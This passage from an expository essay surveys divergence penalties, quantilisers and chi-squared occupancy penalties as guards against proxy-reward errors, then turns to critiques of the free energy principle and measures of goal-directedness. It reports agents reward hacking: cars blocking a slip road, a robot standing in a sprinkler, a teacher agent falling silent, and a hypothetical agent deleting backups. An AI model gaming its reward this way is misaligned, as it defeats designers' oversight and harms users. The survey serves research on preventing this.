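A quantiliser can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, which is 10 here, however high the score, whereas exponential weighting has no such cap. If the wrong score were 20 instead of 10, the agent with β = 0.5 would take the harmful action 92 per cent of the time, while the quantiliser would still take it 1 per cent of the time. A stronger penalty helps a little, but even the best β, about 0.21, gives an average true value of only 1.07.

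The last column of the table shows that KL divergence can be a poor measure of safety. By this measure, the agent with β = 0.5 is closer to the default than the quantiliser, yet it does harm nearly eight times as often. KL divergence grows only logarithmically as the agent's chosen action becomes rarer under the default. Taking an action 10 per cent of the time requires a divergence of 0.37 nats if the default takes it once in a thousand decisions, 1.06 nats if once in a million, and 1.75 nats if once in a billion.

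The example favours the quantiliser. If the score of 10 were correct, the agent with β = 1 would average 8.79 and the quantiliser only 2.08, because the quantiliser uses the ranking of the scores and not their size. Its cap also limits harm only relative to the default, so if the default does harm 10 per cent of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may do harm every time. If it quantilises three decisions separately, a harmful sequence can become 10³ times as likely, so the designer has to apply the cap to whole plans.

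Penalties do better when the proxy's errors are small. In the earlier text generator example, the rare bad answer scores 0.64 and the best answer scores 0.62. Exponential weighting at β = 30 raises average true quality from 0.74 to 0.86, slightly above the peak for best-of-n sampling. The bad answer becomes more likely than the best one only when β exceeds 160. However, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* warns that training with human feedback, which it models as exponential weighting, can amplify the error in a misaligned reward.

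### What the penalty insures against

A divergence penalty protects an agent from errors in its utility function in a precise sense, because the agent chooses as if an adversary could lower its utilities. In Ortega and Lee's version of this game, the adversary, called Nature, subtracts an amount C(x) from the utility of each option x and incurs a loss that grows exponentially with C(x).

Now let C(x) be the amount by which the proxy overrates option x. The exponential price can be converted into a budget:

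Σ p₀(x) exp(βC(x)) ≤ 1

An agent that maximises decision free energy also maximises its average true utility under the worst error that fits this budget. The penalty therefore protects the agent against every error within the budget, including unforeseen ones.

But within this set, the proxy can overrate an option x by at most −(1/β) ln p₀(x). For an option with a default probability of 0.001, that is 6.9 at β = 1 and 13.8 at β = 0.5. The proxy in the example overrates the harmful action by 20, so the set doesn't include that error for either agent. It would include an error of that size only if β were below 0.35.

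The budget also requires the average error under the default to be zero or negative, because otherwise the average of the exponentials would exceed 1. A proxy that overrates some actions must therefore underrate others to stay within the budget. A proxy that is right about everything except one overrated action always exceeds it, even if it overrates that action only slightly.

For errors outside the set, a weaker guarantee remains. Writing F for the decision free energy computed with the proxy,

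average true utility ≥ F − (1/β) ln Σ p₀(x) exp(βC(x))

In the example with β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.32 − 6.27 = −4.95. The agent's true average of 0.45 is higher, but a guarantee of at least −4.95 doesn't help a designer whose default policy already averages 0.99. To calculate the guarantee, the designer must also know roughly how large the errors are and how often the default policy encounters them.

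### The score as evidence

A second argument for these penalties comes from Bayesian statistics. If developers train a language model on reward alone, its best policy is to produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, and would still be a problem because nobody wants a model that can write only one thing.

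With a KL penalty, training instead pulls the model towards a target called the exponential policy, which is a Bayesian posterior with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Training is then variational inference, the same approximation that an active inference agent uses to form beliefs. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation. As support, they cite Generative Distributional Control, which isn't reinforcement learning but gets comparable results by minimising a different divergence from such a target.

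On the Bayesian reading, training can fail because the developer defined the wrong target, or because they defined the right one and approximated it badly. The harmful action in the example results from a wrong target. At β = 1, a proxy score of 10 counts as evidence of 22,026 to 1 in favour of that action over one that scores 0. This evidence is false, and even exact inference from it produces an agent that does harm 86 per cent of the time.

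Korbak and colleagues accept that a reward model is always a proxy. In two of the studies they cite, human raters agreed with one another on only 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons. The Bayesian reading does not determine how much weight such evidence deserves, so a designer has to decide that when choosing β.

It allows targets other than exponential ones. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can keep the original distribution and delete every text that contains a swear word. If 80 per cent of texts pass, no text becomes more than 1.25 times as likely as before. A quantiliser's target has the same form, with "scores in the top tenth" as the test, and its cap comes from this form.

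### When errors have heavy tails

Whether low divergence from the default keeps the proxy score from rising far depends on how often the default produces extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are a standard example. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the default policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the default. They pick a threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to, say, 10/t, which contributes at least 10 to the average whatever the threshold. The table shows the divergence this requires for a heavy-tailed default, whose score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for a light-tailed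 one, whose score exceeds t with probability e^−t.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

With a heavy tail, the agent can exploit rarer and more extreme scores while its behaviour gets closer to the default. No positive β prevents this, because the normalising constant Z is always infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum. With a light tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats, and any limit on divergence also limits the average score.

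If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy that barely departs from the default must have almost the same true utility as the default. The proxy score can therefore be enormous with almost no gain in true utility. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is a little strong, since the same assumption also rules out a large loss.

The result also applies to language models because a text is fully determined by its tokens. A suitable distribution over whole texts therefore determines the probabilities of each next token, and the divergence at each token is no greater than the total.

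These theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would rise together during ordinary training. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence. An agent at the cap can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may let the quality of its ordinary answers slip to do so.

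#### Errors that do no lasting damage

The result is more encouraging when the proxy score is true utility plus an independent error, and both are light-tailed. If the utility has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as the designer weakens the penalty to allow more optimisation, even though the proxy is never exactly right.

Kwa and colleagues find the same division when an agent keeps only answers that score above a threshold, much as a quantiliser does. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, a very high score usually reflects both high quality and a large error, so selection improves quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score nearly always reflects one extreme error, so the selected answers are no better on average than ordinary ones. A quantiliser with a very small q would therefore lose its advantage over the default, although its cap on harm would still hold.

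Whether the proxy's errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one point of average quality, and none on the others. It is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But a score of 10 comes far more often from a near-average answer with a large positive error than from an answer whose quality is 10. However high the score threshold for selection, the selected answers' quality is on average less than one point above the mean.

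#### What reward models looked like

To see which case applied in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with about 7 billion. They used them to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and so light-tailed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

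Random samples seldom reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for texts that Starling would score highly. Using the best one they found in 1 per cent of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and require 13.35 nats of divergence, a very small gain for so large a divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. The measurements, published in 2024, also cover only two small models, and they concern the scores themselves, not the errors in them.

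Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why too much optimisation made answers worse in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments. If the small reward models' errors had been both light-tailed and independent of quality, further optimisation should have kept helping. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent of quality, because the features that earn an answer an undeserved score also make it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of training with human feedback.

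Bounding the reward would rule out heavy tails, and designers of game-playing agents have often clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. But clipping is a mistake when extreme outcomes matter. A trading program with clipped rewards, for example, could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### When the default is an imitation

So far the default policy has been one the designer trusts. For a language model, it is usually a prediction of what people would write, learned from a finite amount of text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an agent close to a prediction of what trustworthy people would do is a much weaker safeguard than keeping it close to what they would actually do.

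The gap exists even for a single choice. Suppose a careful administrator never deletes the backups, but a program that imitates her is uncertain about this and gives deletion a probability of 1 per cent. The imitation is good, since her behaviour diverges from it by only 0.01 nats. An agent that uses the imitation as its default and copies it exactly has zero divergence from that default, but its divergence from the administrator is infinite because it sometimes deletes the backups and she never does.

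If the reference policy deletes the backups 1 per cent of the time, an agent whose reward favours deletion can raise that probability. Deleting them every time gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats.

#### A cheap way out of the imitation

Cohen and colleagues state this as a theorem about an ideal imitator. The imitator starts with every computer program that could predict the human's actions, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The theorem applies when an agent faces a situation that has never occurred in its history.

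For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event and then maximises the proxy. Because the two programs' predictions have been identical so far, no amount of past data changes their relative weight, which is set by their lengths. If the additional clause takes 30 bits, the longer program has about one billionth of the original's weight.

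Although the second program's share is only one billionth, an agent under a KL penalty can switch to that program's behaviour for a total penalty of 30 × 0.693, or 20.8 nats. It incurs this penalty once and can then maximise the proxy for the rest of its life with no further penalty. A realistic clause would be longer, since it has to describe the event, the proxy utility and a search for good policies, but all of these can still be short compared with a lifetime of actions. A quantiliser with q = 0.1, applied to whole plans, would raise the chance of this behaviour from one in a billion to at most one in 100 million.

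More training data barely helps. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so the simplest of them takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

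Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability directly, would make matters worse. A limit of 0.05 on that distance would let an agent delete the backups 5 per cent of the time, even if the default policy were the administrator's own and never deleted them. A KL limit would at least rule out any action that the default policy never takes.

#### The silent teacher

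The ideal imitator can't run on any computer, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art for open models at the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the agent's default policy. The reward was a program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats.

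The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to fall silent too, and the program scores an empty reply at a neutral 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its divergence budget on the first few silences. After that, the default predicted more silence, so continuing required little further divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less reliably.

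A policy that diverges from its default by 10 nats can make a behaviour certain when its probability under the default is about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence, as the agent did. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than its measured divergence suggested. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as an automated judge, chose the untrained model over the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent.

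In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. Over 256 tokens, a seemingly strict limit of 0.08 nats per token adds up to about 20 nats, the budget that produced the silent teacher.

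The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also leaves part of the theory untested. The theorem predicts that agents will find policies that are simple because they maximise reward, but silence is simple for other reasons.

#### Asking when in doubt

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the default. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to the administrator deleting backups, the imitator does too, and a finite KL limit then forbids deletion.

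The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to the person restarting a server and 0.3 to her waiting, while another assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The minimums are 0.4 and 0.3, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the correct model is in the set, an agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any limit on the first also applies to the second.

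Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. An agent kept close to it also needs people available to answer its questions, although it should ask less often over time. Cohen and colleagues concede that ruling out whatever a person might never do also rules out some brilliant ideas.

### Small changes in action, large changes in the world

All these results measure departures from the default by the agent's actions, which can miss large changes in the states it reaches. In diabetes treatment, for example, a controller that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each dose stays close to the default in every action, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure instead, which is how often the agent visits each state and takes each action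 there.

They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the default policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy yields less true reward than the default policy does. The example with the harmful action counts as reward hacking, and its proxy has a correlation of r = 0.74 with the true reward.

They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities without taking a logarithm:

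χ² = Σ μ(x)² / μ₀(x) − 1

Here x is a state together with an action, and μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the default. If σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the default, then

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a leftover that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the default policy. A new policy can raise the leftover's average by at most the leftover's standard deviation times √χ². Any larger gain in the proxy must come partly from an increase in the true reward.

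Applied to the example, the theorem gives a floor under each policy's gain in true value over the default.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Penalty, β = 0.5 | 5.9 | −0.60 | −0.54 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 732 | −11.0 | −9.3 |

Unlike KL divergence, χ² ranks the three policies correctly. It also blocks the heavy-tailed trick in the earlier table. Raising the chance of a score above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 0.1 per cent takes only 0.02 nats of KL divergence but a χ² of about a million. The protection is incomplete because the theorem assumes that the rewards have finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack.

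The theorem's requirement that the proxy be reasonable is also a strong assumption. If the harmful action were truly worth −100, its one appearance in a thousand decisions would make the correlation slightly negative, and the theorem would not apply. A designer who had never seen the harmful action could not tell that this was the case.

The theorem also does not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain is never positive. And the agent cannot do anything that the default policy never does.

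#### Why a penalty on actions falls short

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no time-averaged penalty on action probabilities can give a similar guarantee. Suppose the default policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of permanently breaking a working machine, and the proxy mistakenly rewards the broken state. A new policy raises the chance to 2 in 1,000.

While the machine works, the KL divergence at each step is 0.0004 nats. After 1,000 steps, the machine has a 37 per cent chance of still working under the default policy and a 14 per cent chance under the new one. If breakage is ten times rarer and the period ten times longer, those percentages barely change, but the divergence per step is ten times smaller. The average penalty per step can therefore be made as small as one likes while the damage stays about the same.

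The total penalty is about 0.17 nats and, unlike the average, does not shrink as the period grows. This is another reason to watch totals, as Cohen and colleagues advise. But 0.17 nats is a small penalty for wrecking a quarter of the machines.

#### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five simulations, each with a proxy that agents were known to exploit:

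- In traffic control, a few automated cars should shorten everyone's journey, but the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, they block a slip road so that traffic on the motorway flows freely.
- In a pandemic, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- For a chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the truth, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.
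- In a tomato garden, a robot should water the plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
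| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
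| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the penalties on actions did little more than keep the agent at its default, while the penalties on occupancy improved on it. The best glucose policy closed 86 per cent of the gap between the default and an agent trained on the true reward, but the best pandemic policy closed only 21 per cent.

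Traffic is the exception, because penalties on states alone did no better there than penalties on actions. Only penalties on states and actions together did better, and the margin was small. In the tomato garden, two of the penalised agents beat the agent trained on the true reward, so the last row is not a strict upper limit.

The comparison also overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the table reports each one at the strength that gave the most *true* reward. A designer with only a proxy couldn't identify that strength. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice would matter less with them.

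#### Chatbots and agents

The chatbot column has gaps because the two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. The state is the text so far, and the only way to reach a given text is to write it token by token, so controlling the tokens also controls the states. The usual KL penalty on a chatbot's answers therefore avoids the problem with the insulin and the machine, though χ² still did slightly better in the test.

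The equivalence no longer holds when a model acts on something other than its own text. A program that edits files, sends messages or buys things can reach the same state through many different sequences of actions, and other people and programs affect what happens next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ as developers began training models over many turns and with tools. Such training is now common.

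An occupancy penalty is harder to apply because a program has to estimate how often each policy reaches each state, whereas it can compute the divergence between two sets of action probabilities directly. Laidlaw and colleagues alternate between training the agent and training a second neural network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the default's. They penalise the agent where the network can easily tell the two apart.

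Such a penalty depends on the policy only through its effects on the world, so it does not fit SatisfIA's exception for objectives that leave the world out. It also covers only what the state records. If the glucose controller's state holds only glucose levels and doses, a change that damages the patient's kidneys without altering those values does not increase the penalty.

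## Do these objectives explain goal-directed behaviour?

A designer can give an insulin controller a divergence penalty without believing that anything in nature has one. Some researchers make broader claims. Karl Friston and his colleagues hold that free energy describes everything that persists, including every creature with goals. Some AI safety researchers use maximum entropy to measure how goal-directed a system is. Other researchers argue that entropy explains why living things have goals. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, a measure of goal-directedness could be accurate without explaining why a system has goals.

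### The free energy principle

The principle concerns systems that keep a boundary between themselves and their surroundings and keep returning to the same range of states. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, divide the variables into four groups. For a cell, the internal states are its chemistry, and the external states are everything outside it. Sensory states, such as those of the cell's surface, carry influences inwards, and active states carry influences outwards. The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket. Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside and the outside have to be statistically independent:

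p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Suppose an outdoor temperature sensor controls the boiler in a house. Half of all days are cold. The sensor reads "cold" on 90 per cent of cold days and 10 per cent of warm ones. The boiler runs 95 per cent of the time when the sensor reads "cold" and 5 per cent of the time when it reads "warm". It therefore runs on 86 per cent of cold days and 14 per cent of warm ones, so anyone who hears it can make a good guess about the weather. But the weather affects the boiler only through the sensor's reading, which is the blanket. When the sensor reads "cold", the boiler runs 95 per cent of the time whether or not the day is cold.

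The argument starts from p(x), the probability of finding the system in state x in the long run, which determines how surprising that state is. The system's average movement is

movement = (Q − Γ) × slope of the surprise

Γ is the strength of the random noise, and the part of the movement that depends on it takes the system towards less surprising states. Q makes the system circulate among equally surprising states. If an animal's temperature averages 37 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, then 38 degrees is 2 nats more surprising than 37, and the animal tends to cool down.

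The next step is to link the boiler's internal state to the weather outside. When the sensor reads "cold", the boiler runs 95 per cent of the time, and the day is cold with a probability of 90 per cent. When it reads "warm", the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. Friston and his colleagues treat the average internal state for each reading as encoding the probability of cold weather given that reading, so a boiler that runs 95 per cent of the time encodes a 90 per cent belief that the day is cold. They argue that such internal states move, on average, in a way that reduces variational free energy, and so look as if they were performing Bayesian inference about the outside.

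One worry is that this description covers too much. A cup of tea at room temperature also fluctuates around its usual state and drifts back, and the same equation describes it. Because surprise is calculated from where the system usually is, saying that the system "avoids surprising states" only restates where it usually is. This differs from the earlier complaint that everything maximises some function chosen afterwards, because here the system's own statistics determine the function, for the tea as well as for the animal.

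Friston and colleagues embrace the breadth of the free-energy principle, applying it to "anything that exists". They call the derivation alone "just a theoretical exercise", and think it becomes more interesting when an engineer writes down a model and builds a system that behaves as the model describes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that a principle covering both bacteria and human brains is a poor starting point for understanding brains. He also finds it easier to think of a thermostat as turning on the heat when it gets cold than as predicting warmth and making the prediction come true.

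In a later paper, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call a system "strange" if it can be described as inferring its own actions as well as the world outside. A person reaching for a light switch in the dark does something similar when she works out from touch where her hand has gone. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange systems may be the right ones for describing sentient behaviour. This added condition would exclude the tea, but minimising free energy does not by itself distinguish agents from other systems, because ordinary systems do it too.

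### Gaps in the derivation

The derivation is also in dispute. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. One requires that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly, and the other that they be statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

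For example, two friends might influence each other only through letters, but both remember the old ones. Someone who has read only today's letter can then still learn a lot about what one friend knows by questioning the other.

The effect can be large. Suppose the inside and outside of a system have no contact except through a fluctuating signal, which pushes each side by twice its current value. The signal and both sides drift back towards zero at the same rate and receive equal amounts of independent noise. The correlation between the two sides is then 0.67. Holding the current signal fixed lowers it only to 0.50, but a Markov blanket requires zero.

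Some later papers add a condition that removes parts of Q. Biehl and colleagues show that one such condition, combined with the first definition, forces the four groups into a chain. The outside interacts directly only with the sensory states, the sensory states interact with the active states, and only the active states interact directly with the inside. In an animal built like this, signals from the eyes could reach the brain only through the muscles.

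They also found a counterexample to the original argument's central lemma, which expresses the system's movement in terms of a belief encoded by its internal states alone. The argument's next step is to conclude that this belief equals the Bayesian posterior because the gap between them has zero slope. But a gap can have zero slope without being zero, as with a clock that is always ten minutes slow.

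Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations are correct but that none undermines the principle. They restrict the principle to blankets that arise because many variables do not influence each other directly, and they admit that early papers did not make this explicit. They attribute the gap to inference being approximate rather than exact. But nothing limits the size of the gap, and if any belief counts as an approximation, however bad, then calling the process inference tells us little about what the system has worked out.

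Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the conditions on very simple systems with linear equations, noise and weak influences between variables. They found that the conditions hold only when agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, which is unlikely in living things. For example, an animal's muscles do not generally affect the world in the same way that the world affects its eyes. Three of the four researchers also wrote the critique of expected free energy described earlier.

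Even where the conditions hold, the principle may reveal little about what a system will do. It describes the average movement over every history that leads to the same blanket state, but an individual system's next move also depends on its own history. In one of their examples, a system spirals in towards a resting point, although its average movement for each blanket state points away from it. In their approximation, the average matches the real behaviour only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. They compare the principle to the claim that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do.

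Two comments defended the principle. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the critique found a real ambiguity but argue that it misinterprets surprise and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the derivations "largely correct" on two points and agrees that the version based on states is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. Friston's 2022 paper on strange systems uses such a version. Friston's co-author Lancelot Da Costa wrote his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), on the principle's mathematical foundations. In it, he says that what he found as a student was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous underpinnings.

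In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more philosophical objection, that the theory treats a feature of a statistical model as a physical boundary in the world. Markov blankets come from statistics, where they show which variables a modeller can ignore. In the house example, suppose the owner also turns up the boiler in December, whatever the sensor reads. December days are more often cold, so the sensor's reading alone no longer makes the boiler statistically independent of the weather. The blanket then has to include the date, even though the date is not part of the house's physical boundary.

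Biehl and colleagues note that these technical problems do not affect models in which the agent is assumed from the start to minimise free energy. The criticism therefore does not apply to the agents that found the cue in the T-shaped maze. But their success is no evidence that animals work in the same way, let alone inanimate objects such as cups of tea.

### Measuring how goal-directed something is

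The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn that idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, they proceed as follows:

1. They choose which variables count as the system's decisions, and a utility function it might be pursuing.
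2. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. They find which of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour.
4. They subtract the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random.

Using the most random policy keeps the prediction free of assumptions beyond the utility level. In a Markov decision process, these policies follow the soft Bellman equation from earlier, with a uniform default and a different β for each level of utility. The score is

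MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n))]

where n is the number of actions available at a decision and the average is over what the system actually does.

A mouse is in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right. The cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its expected utility is 0.6. The most random policy with that utility has β = ln 2 and also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.500. Uniform guessing gives −0.693, so MEG, the difference between the two, is 0.193 nats.

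| Chance of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 0.693 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.495 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.193 |

The score measures evidence that the mouse's behaviour is not an accident, so a mouse that mostly avoids the cheese scores the same as one that mostly finds it. At 0.193 nats per choice, an observer would typically need about 24 choices before the goal explained the behaviour 100 times better than chance did. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. The score is zero if the mouse cannot affect whether it gets the cheese.

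For a single decision, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the policy's divergence from uniform behaviour minus its divergence from the best-fitting model. Decision free energy penalises divergence from uniform behaviour. Under MEG, the same divergence is evidence of a goal, but only to the extent that the proposed utility can account for it.

Suppose the apple-buying robot from earlier can bring home 0, 3 or 6 apples and always brings 3. Its policy is 1.099 nats from uniform. If the utility is one point per apple, the robot's MEG is zero, because the uniform policy is the most random one that averages 3 apples. If the utility rewards bringing exactly 3 apples, its MEG is 1.099 nats. The measure can therefore miss an agent with an aspiration if the observer considers only utilities that rise with the number of apples.

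When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of candidates, such as the functions a neural network can represent, and take the highest score. They also prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome. Buying a ticket can therefore be evidence that a traveller has a goal, even before the journey. But the theorem also means that a high score cannot show whether the traveller wants the journey or just the ticket.

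The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent has to get from one top corner to the other without entering a cliff along the top row, and wind blows it an extra square upwards on 30 per cent of its moves. The first experiment made the agent act randomly for some fraction of its moves. With 10 per cent random moves, its score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility the network found. With 50 per cent, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9.

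They then gave optimal agents goals of different sizes.

| Squares in each arm of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is bigger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it, although the score rises slightly at the end. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like an agent whose goal is only those squares. In the first row, the best utility in the network's class would score at least 37.8 if the network could represent the actual reward, but the search found only 34.3. MacDermott and colleagues describe their search as giving only a lower bound.

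The choice of variables matters even more. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, so measuring a language model's goals over the text it writes would be uninformative. An agent can also look aimless if the observer leaves out the variable it cares about. The score applies only to the situations the agent meets, and two almost identical policies can have very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the world. Calculating the score requires access to the environment, not just recorded behaviour, and may take too long for large problems.

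### Goals, ability and point of view

Some later researchers object that MEG mixes up wanting something with being able to get it. They include Tom Everitt, who helped to develop MEG. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the use an agent makes of its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

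A hypothetical mouse always follows its nose, which points towards the cheese only 80 per cent of the time. A second mouse's nose always points towards the cheese, but the mouse follows it only 80 per cent of the time. Both have a MEG of 0.193 for the cheese. On the new measure, the first mouse scores 0.6/0.6 = 1 and the second scores 0.6/1 = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a language model can do by testing it on parts of a task separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. They first ask it only to measure a block, then calculate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully when building.

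Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of the job, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Developers have since replaced these models, and the tests left out reasoning models, which often invented their own measurements. The method is the lasting contribution, but it works only if the tests of the separate parts bring out a model's full ability. A model that is careless in those tests too will seem less able than it is, and therefore more goal-directed.

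*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares language models with the optimal policy in grid worlds. As the grids got larger and had more obstacles, the agents chose fewer optimal moves, their choices became more random, and their policies diverged further from the optimal one. An agent could show this pattern because it was pursuing the goal less or because it found the task harder, so these measures need a separate estimate of ability.

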